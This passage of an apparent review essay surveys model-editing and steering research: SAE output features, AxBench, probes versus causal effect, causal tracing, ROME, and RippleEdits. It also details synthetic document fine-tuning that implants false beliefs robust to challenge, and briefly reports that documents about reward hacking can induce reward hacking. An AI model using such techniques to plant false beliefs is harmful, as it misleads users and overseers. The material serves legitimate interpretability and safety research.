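Arad and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure. Both of their scores start from the *logit lens*, which treats a vector from the middle of the network as if it had come out of the last layer, and lists the words it would promote. For a feature with direction d, the word scores are

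ℓ(d) = Uᵀ LN(d)

where U is the fixed matrix that turns the residual stream into word scores, and LN is the rescaling that the model applies just before it. The 20 tokens with the highest scores form a set L.

The input score measures whether the feature responds to those same tokens. Arad and colleagues took up to 100 sentences in which the feature was strongly active and collected the token in each sentence that activated it most. If T is the set of those tokens, then

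S_in = |{t ∈ T : t ∈ L}| / |T|

The output score measures whether turning up the feature makes the model produce the tokens in L. Arad and colleagues gave the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and amplified the feature by a large factor. They then found the token in L that ranked highest among the model's predictions. If that token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary contains |V| tokens, then

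P = (1 − r/|V|) · p  and  S_out = P_after − P_before

With a neutral opening they could leave out P_before, so scoring a feature took a single run of the model, or about six seconds.

The "primary" feature from layer 8 has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005, while the "hair" feature from layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. The groups described earlier, input features in the first half of the layers and output features in the last third, are based on these scores. A few features scored high on both, but they tended to steer badly. For example, turning up a layer-18 feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly.

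To test whether the output score predicts successful steering, Arad and colleagues steered with each feature on 50 neutral openings, such as "She saw a", and let the model generate up to 20 tokens. Their main measure, *generation success*, is the average number of tokens from L in the generated text. It was about 0.5 to 0.6 when they used all the features, and 1.1 to 1.4 when they kept only those with an output score of at least 0.9. Dropping the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Some of the gain comes from depth, since features from roughly the last 40% of layers averaged about 0.8 without any filtering. But filtering those late features by output score raised their average to 1.1 to 1.4, so depth does not explain the whole gain.

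However, the output score is high when amplifying a feature promotes tokens in L, and generation success counts tokens in L, so a feature that does well on the first measure should do well on the second almost by construction. The logit lens also favours late features, because it ignores what the remaining layers would do to the vector. Arad and colleagues point out that many early features have sensible word lists, but a sensible list may not describe a feature's effects. A feature for distress that made the model gentler without making it write "distress" would score close to zero on both measures, however useful it was.

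### What AxBench adds

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, built a benchmark that does not count tokens from L. It covers 500 concepts at each layer tested. A steering method has to work the concept into the model's answer to an ordinary instruction, and an AI judge gives the answer 0, 1 or 2 points for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

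score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

which counts as 0 if any of the three is 0. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give some examples. With a feature for alcohol turned up, Gemma 2 9B correctly answered that "good evening" in French is "Bonsoir", then added a warning about excessive drinking. This earned 2 points for the concept, 2 for relevance and 1 for fluency, or 1.5 overall. With a feature for China turned up, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. It got full marks for the concept but none for relevance, so it scored 0.

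The table gives average scores for Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers. The SAE results come from the original benchmark and from a later run by Arad and colleagues, who tested SAEs with and without their filter. Difference in means steers along the difference between the model's average activations with and without the concept. ReFT-r1 learns a steering direction from labelled examples, and LoRA fine-tunes a small set of added weights.

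| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features, original benchmark | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, later run, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, later run, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Filtering by output score raised the layer-20 result from 0.293 to 0.546. Because the judge checks the whole answer for the concept, this improvement partly answers the charge of circularity. The higher score is still only about half that achieved by simply prompting the model to include the concept.

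The size of the gain is also less certain than it looks. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the original benchmark's results, but compared with their own unfiltered run, the filter multiplied the score by about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The benchmark pairs each concept with one feature, so filtering out a feature also removes its concept from the average. The filtered score therefore covers an easier set of concepts and doesn't help a developer whose concept has no good output feature. Wu and colleagues add that their automatically generated concept labels often describe single tokens and miss more abstract ideas. Even here, then, good steering often means little more than getting a word into the text.

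AxBench gives no reason to prefer later layers as such. The best filtered SAE score came from layer 20, about halfway through the network. Difference in means and ReFT-r1 also did better at the earlier of the two layers, both on this model and on Gemma 2 2B. A feature can strongly affect the output without being near it. Late steering did have the practical advantage that increasing its strength made the concept more prominent fairly steadily, while in earlier layers the concept score rose and then fell. At both depths, stronger steering made the answers less relevant to the instruction.

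Later work casts some doubt on the output score. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled SAE features by matching their activity to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". At both layers 17 and 32, features chosen this way steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA on several of the site's forums, though less well than prompting. They also required a minimum output score, but removing that requirement made only a modest difference. Bad labels may therefore have caused much of the poor performance in the original benchmark. If so, knowing accurately what activates a feature is more useful than Arad and colleagues' results suggest. However, Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the available SAEs.

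### Readable before it is causal

AxBench gives developers a reason for caution about editing a model where a probe best detects a concept, as they often do. Linear probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts, with an average score of 0.94 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. But steering along the probes' directions scored only 0.098, the second-worst result of any method.

*Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) studies how a model represents its conversation partner's expertise when it has to infer this from context, and finds a wide gap between the layer where the expertise is easiest to read and the layers where changing it has an effect. A probe reads it best at layer 8, but changing it there has no effect. Adding the same difference in activations past the midpoint of the network recovers most of the effect, which begins near layer 36. There is no such delay when the text states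 the attribute outright. The paper's untested hypothesis is that the gap grows with the amount of inference required. This would matter for correcting behaviour, because a model usually has to infer a concept like "this writer is easily hurt".

A similar gap appears over the course of training. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in their training. On four families of simple tasks, a probe could read the relevant variable almost perfectly from step 1,000 onwards. Xun then pushed the activations along the probe's direction and measured the effect as

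z = (e − μ) / σ

where e is the average change in the right answer's lead over its closest rival, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the changes from equally large pushes in random directions. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, z was between −2 and 2, so the probe's direction did no better than a random one. Four of the other five effects were negative and came in the first 2,000 steps. The only positive one, in the largest model at step 8,000, had gone by step 16,000.

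This is good evidence that a readable direction can be useless for steering, but weaker evidence that steering these models is impossible. Xun steered at only one site, and the measurement noise for the two largest models was larger than any effect in the study. Chance alone would put about two of the 48 results outside the noise range. A repeat on two OLMo-2 models gave weaker results in the same direction.

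When steering along a probe's direction fails, the problem may be the direction rather than the layer. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of syntax, steering along a probe's direction changed nothing at any strength, but replacing the whole activation with one from another prompt changed the behaviour at particular layers. The model was using something in that activation that the probe's direction had missed. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits activations into SAE features and compares those a probe relies on with those the model's output is sensitive to. Removing features that met both criteria flipped the output far more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on.

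These results support choosing features by their causal effect, but they don't show that those features must be in late layers. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) finds that the layer with the strongest causal role in Chameleon-7B, a model that handles text and images, is layer 5 of 32. A probe restricted to the direction used for the intervention was perfectly accurate at that layer. But it also worked well across the first 16 layers, and an unrestricted probe was perfect at every layer, so neither probe could have identified layer 5 by itself.

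### Two phases across the network

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, compared early and late edits on the same task. They gave three models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, prompts such as "Two months from January is". An *input-centred* edit takes the vector at "January" and shifts it towards the average vector for "February". If the edit works, the model should now favour April over March. An *output-centred* edit acts on the last token of the prompt instead. It shifts the vector there from the average for prompts that the model answers with "March" towards the average for those it answers with "April". To measure either edit, Haim and McNamee used

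C = [z′(new) − z′(old)] − [z(new) − z(old)]

where z and z′ are the model's scores for an answer before and after the edit. A positive C means that the edit moved the model towards the new answer.

Input-centred edits had their main effect in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and output-centred edits in the last third. The switch was sharp, and it came at nearly the same depth when the task was about days of the week or hours on a clock. In the later phase, turning the last token's vector towards the new answer worked even when its length stayed the same, while changing only the length did almost nothing.

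The best layer to edit therefore depends on what the edit changes. Replacing January with February is an upstream edit, and it works if it comes early enough for the model to redo the sum. Such edits probably fail in later layers because attention has already copied the month to the last token, so changing the original no longer affects the answer. The result supports using late layers to edit the answer, but it gives no reason to edit the answer instead of the month. The tasks are also unusually constrained, with at most 12 possible answers and one correct answer for each prompt.

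The right depth for an edit can differ even between two closely related quantities. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, studied the choice between "I gave her a book" and "I gave a book to her". Each verb tends to favour one form, a preference linguists call its *verb bias*. After reading sentences in one form, people and language models also tend to reuse it. Zhou and colleagues captured this tendency in Llama 2 13B by recording the activations at the verb after several sentences in the same form, then adding the resulting vectors to new sentences without that context.

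Before adding the vectors, they edited one of two quantities inside them. The first was the verb's bias b, which runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the verb always takes the form with "to". The second was an error signal,

e = b − s

where s is 1 if the earlier sentences used the form with "to" and 0 if they used the other. The error is large when the verb appears in a form it rarely takes. Editing the bias changed the model's preferences from layer 5, the earliest they tried. Editing the error signal had no significant effect at layer 10 but worked from layer 15 onwards, even though the form of the earlier sentences was already readable before that. Zhou and colleagues infer that the model first has to combine the verb's bias with the form of the sentence, and that until then there is no error signal to edit.

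Layer 15 is still in the first half of this 40-layer model. An edit can fail because it comes too early, but it may only need to move a few layers later, to where the model has formed the concept, not all the way to the output.

### From words to dispositions

The "hair" feature is useful for making a model write about hair, but most unwanted behaviour is not tied to a particular word. A model that flatters people might call an essay "brilliant", compare the writer to Chekhov, or not mention that the argument makes no sense. Suppressing the features that promote "brilliant" would prevent only the first of these.

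*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes a clear case in which controlling a word does not control a decision. When models reason step by step, they often mention several candidate answers before choosing one. The paper takes a model's full internal state just before it mentions one candidate and replaces it with the state from just before a mention of another. This had a large effect on which candidate the model mentioned next, but the eventual answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the swap. The paper also acknowledges that the swap was almost bound to affect the next mention, because the state just before a word has to contain whatever the later layers need to produce that word. Similarly, output features promote certain words nearly by definition, so we learn little from their success about why the model would have chosen those words.

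Some evidence comes from broader behaviours. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, steered models towards a chosen sentiment and away from toxic language. They found that ranking features by how differently they activate on good and bad examples was a poor way to choose them. Replacing half of the top 100 features with random ones from ranks 50 to 150 sometimes worked better. Adding features that point in similar directions to the top-ranked ones also helped. On Llama 2 7B, the success rate for avoiding toxic language was 63% without steering, 81% with one standard way of choosing features, and 85% when similar features were added. But toxicity depends unusually heavily on word choice. Several of the features they selected for this task in Gemma 2 2B respond to profanity, vulgar expressions or anger, so a model can improve a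 lot just by avoiding certain words. Refusals may also depend heavily on wording, since they often use stock phrases.

For traits that depend less on vocabulary, the best depth varies. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) steers concepts that contribute to jealousy, such as the other person's superiority, and finds that the effect peaks in the middle to late layers of most models. But *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) steers a model towards more demanding kinds of thinking and finds that early edits give better text. Steering at layer 5 or 10 could move the model from just listing information to approaching a task through analysis and interpretation. At layers 15 and 20, a probe still detected the intended shift, but the text often became unstable.

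Downstream editing may be enough if developers can list the unwanted outputs and suppress each one, even if the underlying disposition remains. AxBench and Arad and colleagues' experiments do not test this, because they measure whether steering can add a concept to a text, while correcting a fault usually means removing something. Amplifying one feature can be enough to make a word appear, but suppressing one of several features that promote it may not keep it out. The missing test would suppress one form of flattery, such as explicit praise for bad essays, and then check whether the model flatters the writer in some other way.

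## The case that the training target matters more than the place

The arguments for editing upstream and for editing near the output both rest on the assumption that the place of an edit largely determines how far its effects spread. ROME gives a reason to doubt this. If its narrow objective is what limits its edits, moving them to another layer won't help much.

The third position holds that the training target and the data matter more than the place of the edit. If so, moving an edit without changing its target should make little difference, while changing the target or the data should make a large difference even if the edit stays in the same place.

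### Causal tracing, step by step

Much of the case rests on a test of causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues used to choose ROME's layers. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate the method with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. Run the model on the prompt and save its activations at every token and layer. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
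2. Run it again, but add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" as they enter the network. The model now has little to tell it which building the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. Keep the noise, but at one token and layer, overwrite the activation with the saved one. Let the remaining layers run as usual.
4. Record how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers. Repeat for every token and layer.

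The result is a grid of scores. Hase and colleagues express each one as a fraction,

T = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_clean − p_noised)

where 0 means that restoring the activation did nothing and 1 means that it brought the answer back completely. If one restoration raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.3, for example, T would be about 0.32. In practice, researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers at once.

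The MLP scores, averaged over many prompts, are highest in the early-to-middle layers, at the subject's last token. Meng and colleagues took this as a reason to edit there.

### Does the trace show where to edit?

An average can hide a lot of variation between facts. Hase and colleagues traced 652 CounterFact facts through the MLPs of the 28-layer GPT-J. ROME and MEMIT edit this model within layers 4 to 9, but for many facts the trace peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If the trace showed where to edit, ROME should do worse on those facts.

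To find out, they used ROME to insert a false answer for each fact at nine different layers, one at a time. They measured success with a *rewrite score*,

R = (p′ − p) / (1 − p)

where p and p′ are the probabilities of the new answer before and after the edit. A score of 1 means that the edit raised the probability as far as it could go.

ROME averaged 99% at layer 6, its usual layer in this model, and over 96% at every other layer they tried except the last. At layer 6, facts with stronger traces were, if anything, slightly harder to edit (the correlation was −0.13). At most other layers there was almost no correlation. A regression shows how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explains:

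| Predictor | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing score | 1.6% |
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once you know which layer ROME edited, the trace adds 0.1 percentage points.

The choice of layer does matter, and it explains 94.7% of the variance in scores. But scores hardly varied outside the last layer, so most of that figure probably reflects ROME's failure there. ROME can apparently insert a new answer at almost any layer except the last, and the trace doesn't help in choosing between the others.

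The finding held on a second dataset, on GPT-2 XL, with a different localization method that sets activations to zero, and when Hase and colleagues scored the edits on paraphrases and neighbouring subjects. They then tried tasks that resembled causal tracing more closely, such as erasing a fact, strengthening it, or recovering the right answer from a noised prompt. Across four editing methods, causal tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variance.

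Their explanation is that information builds up gradually in the residual stream, so a strong enough write in one layer can override what other layers contribute. As they put it, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." On this view, causal tracing can correctly identify where a model stores a fact without showing where a developer should edit it. They still credit the method with helping to reveal the role of the subject's last token, where ROME works better than at other tokens.

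### Random attention heads

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) ask whether a successful edit at some place is evidence that the place is responsible for the behaviour.

The example is truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. An existing method, inference-time intervention, trains a probe on each head to distinguish truthful answers from false ones, and selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. It then adds the average difference between the activations for truthful and false answers at those heads. At first, the choice of heads seemed to matter. Steering the selected heads gave more truthful and informative answers than steering 16 random heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸) on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

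But the comparison was unfair to the random heads. The method computes its steering directions from the same activations that it uses to select heads, so a head with a poor probe is also likely to get a poor direction. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. In each layer, the edit adds this to the residual stream:

⟨a, o⟩ · Σ Wₕbₕ

Here o is the combined output of the layer's heads, and the learned vector a determines how strongly the edit acts on a given input. For each head h, bₕ is the direction added to its output, and Wₕ is the matrix that carries that output into the residual stream. Only the chosen heads are edited, because bₕ is kept at zero for the others. Training raises the probability of truthful answers relative to false ones, up to a threshold.

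With these trained edits, 16 random heads often did as well as the 16 selected ones, and about as well as an edit to all the heads. Wang and Veitch then edited 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them each matched the edit to all the heads, and none of the five had an accurate probe.

This is close to the comparison the third position calls for. A better way of choosing the edit improved the results a great deal when the heads stayed the same, and with the better edit, changing the heads often made no difference. Still, 19 of the 24 single heads fell short, so place seems to matter when an edit is limited to a single head. The test questions also came from the same dataset as the training questions, so it is unclear whether the edits would make the model more truthful in other settings.

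### The reply from the upstream side

Guo and colleagues reply that causal tracing tends to miss the lookup stage. Hase and colleagues warn that their results might differ with other ways of localizing or editing facts.

The choice of test may matter even more. The rewrite score uses the same prompt as the edit, whereas Guo and colleagues found the large gap between places when they tested with multiple-choice questions. They also included random components in their comparison, the kind of control Wang and Veitch ask for.

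So place can matter when the training target is narrow and the test is fairly different from it. Place might matter much less with a richer target.

### Training on documents

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested a much richer target. It used synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which trains a model on many generated documents written as if a claim were true. The developer doesn't choose a layer to edit, or even a sentence for the model to complete.

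Suppose the false claim is that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The process starts with a "universe context", several paragraphs describing a world in which this is true, with supporting details and consequences. A language model lists types of document that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, and proposes ideas for each type. It then writes the documents and revises them. Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents for each fact, averaging about 500 tokens, and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages. They used LoRA to train Llama 3.3 70B to predict this text.

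They compared SDF with two alternatives. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts meant to convince the model of the false fact, and they used the most effective one. For knowledge editing, they used the locate-then-edit method AlphaEdit, which selects a layer by causal tracing and computes a change Δ to an MLP weight matrix W that links the subject to the new object. It adds a constraint to protect the model's other knowledge. If the columns of K₀ are activations from ordinary text (in this case 20,000 samples from Wikipedia), AlphaEdit only allows changes for which

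ΔK₀ = 0, so that (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀.

In principle, the edited matrix gives the same output as before for all of that text. ROME only discourages changes along directions that ordinary text uses heavily, whereas AlphaEdit prevents them.

AlphaEdit edits single statements, for example by changing the ending of "The optimal temperature for cake baking is 350°F" to "450°F". Slocum and colleagues therefore split each universe context into single-sentence claims and edited them all.

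The 24 false facts came in four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Event after the cutoff | 5 | President Trump dropped his "Liberation Day" tariffs within days of announcing them in April 2025 |

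### How deep the beliefs went

Slocum and colleagues use "belief" to mean several measurable properties. A model believes a fact deeply if it uses the fact in related contexts, sticks to it when challenged, and represents it much like things it learned in its original training.

Tests of the first property used tasks in which the fact mattered but was not mentioned. For the cake example, a model might have to write code for a smart oven (a downstream task), describe safety rules in commercial bakeries (a causal implication), or estimate what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance (a Fermi estimate). Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, leaving out ambiguous cases. Prompted and SDF models used the false fact in all three kinds of task, except for egregious facts on the downstream tasks. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not use it.

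For example, one of the subtle facts was that traders unconsciously favour prices that match Fibonacci ratios, which the fictional Dr Elena Marconi supposedly discovered in 2018. When asked whether a master's degree in finance should require more psychology courses, the SDF model answered yes and cited Marconi's research. The AlphaEdit model listed general arguments for both sides and mentioned neither Marconi nor Fibonacci. According to Slocum and colleagues, AlphaEdit often inserts one aspect or consequence of a story without making the model treat the whole story as true.

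Prompting did far worse than SDF once the models were challenged. In one test, an instruction told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. Belief in the false fact fell a lot in the prompted models but only slightly in the SDF models. In a four-turn debate with Claude 4 Sonnet, prompted models often gave up the false fact, while SDF models usually held on to it and sometimes tried to persuade Claude. AlphaEdit's edits also failed when the models were challenged.

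Longer reasoning did little to weaken beliefs implanted by SDF. Slocum and colleagues implanted six of the facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and had it examine its beliefs critically for up to about 1,200 tokens. None of their four ways of lengthening the reasoning consistently weakened the false beliefs, and the model changed its position partway through in 10% of cases or fewer. Across models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, the beliefs were at least as strong in larger models as in smaller ones.

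The internal evidence is harder to interpret. Slocum and colleagues trained probes on ordinary true and false statements, using activations from layer 35 of Llama's 80 layers. After SDF, these probes usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. But they gave much the same result after prompting, even though prompted beliefs collapsed easily, so their classification can't be a reliable sign of deep belief.

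They also ran a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained each probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 facts, then tested it on the one left out. The probes classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false, but they classified all of the false events after the knowledge cutoff, and three of the five before it, as true. Classifying a claim as false doesn't necessarily show that the model disbelieves it, because the probes may partly be detecting words like "surprising", which are unusually common in the synthetic documents.

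### What made the difference

The striking contrast between AlphaEdit and SDF can't show whether target or place matters more, because the methods differ in their objective, their data, how many weights they change and where those weights are. AlphaEdit also has to express a complicated story in isolated sentences. Using many more rewordings of each claim didn't consistently help, so the problem was not simply a lack of examples.

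Slocum and colleagues also varied the training data alone. They kept the total at 40,000 documents but changed how many different prompts they used to generate them, down to a set made up entirely of paraphrases of the universe context. More variety hardly affected performance on direct questions about the fact but greatly improved it on tests of generalization. Because the training method and the trainable weights stayed the same, this is the best evidence in the study for the third position. It would also explain why an edit can look perfect when tested on a paraphrase but fail when the model has to use the fact.

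How the model must use the text during training also matters. In another experiment, the researchers added a warning to every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make the model believe something false. This weakened belief in the egregious false facts but had little effect on belief in the others. They then trained a model on chats instead, with a system prompt saying that the facts were false but the model must pretend they were true. When they removed the prompt, the model no longer believed the facts. They suspect that the training changed how the model role-plays but not its ordinary beliefs.

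The size of the change to the weights mattered less. A rank-1 LoRA update worked much worse than the paper's usual rank-64 update after one pass through the documents, but it implanted beliefs strongly after ten.

### Where SDF fails and what it costs

SDF is least reliable when a claim contradicts basic knowledge about the world. The model trained on the cubic law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when Slocum and colleagues asked the model to find the errors in a text stating the law. The probability that the original model gave to a false claim in multiple-choice questions predicted SDF's success fairly well (r² was near 0.6 on most measures).

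One plausible reason is that much of the model's training data supports basic facts. The model has presumably seen thousands of calculations about orbits and tides that depend on the inverse-square law, and the new documents directly contradict few of them. If so, the concepts that most others depend on may be the hardest to change in this way, which would make it harder to correct a behaviour by changing a central concept.

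Between 2,000 and 10,000 documents were usually enough to implant a plausible fact, but egregious ones benefited from more. For one egregious claim, about a fictitious programming convention, cutting the number of unique documents from 40,000 to 2,000 lowered the rate of belief from 80% to 50%, even with the same number of training steps. Generating the full set cost about $80 per fact with Claude 3.5 Haiku, or $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano, and each fact also needs its own training run.

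Without countermeasures, SDF makes a model bring up the implanted fact where it doesn't belong. One model had learned a false story about the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. When a user asked how the US drug regulator generally evaluates treatments for rare neurological diseases, the model gave Relyvrio as an example, with invented trial results. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data reduced the problem. Slocum and colleagues reduced it further by putting a fixed tag at the start of every synthetic document, without training the model to predict the tag. The model could then learn to associate talking about the fact with the tag, which does not appear in normal use. The trained model still mentioned the fact somewhat more often than the original model did.

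SDF does not always change behaviour, either. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, training models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the sentiment of their answers to direct questions, but not their behaviour on downstream tasks. Training on politically liberal or conservative conversations did influence a downstream task. But Hu, Wright and colleagues found in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that documents that only discuss reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) can make a model do it more or less often. These mixed results count against any simple claim that documents produce deep changes, but they fit the broader view that the choice of training data matters a great deal.

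### Does SDF change the belief at its source?

SDF counts against the version of the upstream view in which developers must find where a model looks up a fact before they can change that fact thoroughly. But SDF could work by changing the fact at its source.

A model learning to predict 40,000 varied documents about baking at 450°F could adjust its last few layers, but those adjustments might have to deal separately with recipes, oven manuals and kitchen safety rules. A single change to what the model retrieves about baking cakes would help with all of them. Slocum and colleagues suggest something similar when they say that diverse documents force a model to integrate the fact broadly with what it already knows. If so, a good training target works because it pushes the change upstream, and the first and third positions are largely compatible.

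Their probes cannot confirm this because they don't show what the model retrieved when it processed the subject. They read the activations at the end of a complete statement, by which point the model may already have retrieved the relevant fact and compared it with the claim. The gravity example also suggests that, for at least some facts, SDF leaves the original knowledge in place for the model to use in other contexts.

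In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) provide evidence that broad generalization doesn't require changing the stored fact. They wanted a single model that would believe any fact placed in a special tag in its system prompt, so that researchers wouldn't need a new SDF run for every fact. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, putting the relevant fact in the tag before each document, and then tested the model on facts not in its training data.

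The original model often went along with a tagged fact, but nearly always said it came from the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger therefore counted a response as belief only if the model acted on the fact without citing the prompt. On simple questions, 9% of the original model's responses met this standard, rising to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. On causal implications and Fermi estimates, the trained model came close to models given ordinary SDF on the same fact, except for events after the knowledge cutoff.

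They also used the Jacobian lens to look for signs of hidden disbelief, measuring how strongly words such as "false" and "incorrect" surfaced in the middle layers. In the original model, these words were much more prominent when the tag contained a false fact than when it contained a true one. In the trained model, they were about as prominent for false facts as for true ones. The pattern was similar in activations from the prompt alone, before the model had written anything. So the training seems to have changed more than the final wording. It may have changed an intermediate judgement about whether to accept the tagged fact, which would be upstream of the answer even though the stored fact was untouched.

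But these beliefs were less robust than those from ordinary SDF. The trained model gave up the false fact more often when a user insisted that reliable sources contradicted it, perhaps because the original fact was still in its weights. Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the false fact without mentioning the tag. The model then matched ordinary SDF on some tests, but they were training directly on their main measure of belief, so the improvement is harder to trust. However, ordinary SDF made models worse at telling real entities from invented ones, an ability that the model trained with tags mostly kept.

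To find out where SDF acts, one could take a model trained with it and switch on the learned changes in only some layers. LoRA makes this easy because it stores the changes separately from the original weights. If the changes in the lookup layers were enough to produce the new answers to Fermi estimates and keep them stable in a debate, SDF would be an upstream edit, even though nobody specified its location. If the changes in later layers were enough, that would be strong evidence against the upstream view. But the layers learned their changes together, so if the changes in one set of layers fail on their own, it may only be because they depend on the rest.

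A cleaner experiment would vary the data and the place independently. Researchers could train only the lookup layers, only the same number of weights in late layers, or only the same number of weights chosen at random, using varied documents in one run and bare statements of the fact in another. If varied documents helped equally in all three places, the third position would be right. If they helped much more in the lookup layers, a good target would still need to be trained in the right place. Guo and colleagues varied the place using short factual prompts, and Slocum and colleagues varied the documents without restricting the place, so neither study varied both.

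## How far edited facts reach: the ripple-effect tests

If the upstream position is right, changing a fact where the model looks it up should also change the answers that depend on it. Since 2023, researchers have tested this by editing one fact and asking the model about others that follow from it. The first scores were poor, and they have since risen much more on some kinds of question than on others.

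### One new sibling for Prince

Cohen and colleagues make the ripple effect precise by treating a model's knowledge as a graph K of triples (subject e, relation r, object o). For an edit

δ: (e, r, o) → (e, r, o′)

R(δ) is the set of triples that the model must add, change or delete in K to match the world after the edit. The size of this set, |R(δ)|, is the edit's *severity*. Moving Rome from Italy to France is a severe edit because it also changes the Colosseum's country, Rome's language and many other facts. Giving the musician Prince a new sibling affects far fewer facts.

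The RippleEdits benchmark covers only facts within two steps of the edited subject or object. The table shows its six criteria applied to a false edit that makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of Prince.

| Criterion | Example question | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who are Nicholas Carminowe's siblings? | Now includes Prince |
| Compositionality I | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Now includes Carminowe's profession |
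| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Now includes Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Now includes Carminowe |
| Preservation | Who is a sibling of Prince, other than Carminowe? | Still Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | Same as before |

Preservation and relation specificity check for unwanted spread, while the other four criteria measure wanted spread. A developer needs both kinds of score, because an edit that made the model answer "Nicholas Carminowe" to every question about Prince would pass the subject aliasing and Compositionality II tests but ruin the model's other knowledge of him.

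Researchers use "ripple effect" in conflicting ways. In *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) use it for damage to other facts, and write that editing methods aim to eliminate it completely. Cohen and colleagues use it for the changes to related facts that should follow from an edit, so an edit that changed only its target would usually have failed.

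### Scores on RippleEdits

The paper's abstract reports 5,000 edits, but its three subsets add up to 4,000. Of these, 2,000 are recent facts from Wikidata, a public database. The rest are false versions of existing facts, 1,000 about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 about subjects with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages. Cohen and colleagues used hand-written rules and templates for 54 relations to generate about 19 to 27 test questions per edit on average.

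They tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND, which trains a second network to turn ordinary fine-tuning gradients into more local edits. The models were GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, LLaMA 7B, GPT-NeoX 20B and GPT-3, though they couldn't edit GPT-3's weights. They counted only edits that worked on the direct question, so a low score can't be the result of a failed edit. They also counted only test questions for which the model already knew the underlying facts.

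The weight-editing methods scored between 38% and 66% when averaged over the six criteria. Subject aliasing was easy, with accuracy of at least 86.8% in every setting. The table shows accuracy on four harder criteria for GPT-2 XL, averaged over the three subsets.

| Criterion | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 26.5 | 29.0 | 39.1 |
| Compositionality I | 37.9 | 35.3 | 17.0 |
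| Compositionality II | 37.7 | 39.1 | 13.6 |
| Relation specificity | 37.6 | 39.1 | 34.4 |

The last row is the most worrying because it suggests that even narrow edits aren't safe. After an edit, the model got more than 60% of these questions wrong, although it had answered them correctly before and the edit had no bearing on them. The edits also failed to spread to related facts that should have changed.

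Cohen and colleagues also read 200 failures for each of several combinations of model and method. After ROME edits, the model gave its original answer in only about 20% to 27% of the failures. More often it gave a different wrong answer or a non-answer such as "unknown". An old fact that survives the edit can therefore directly explain only a minority of these failures.

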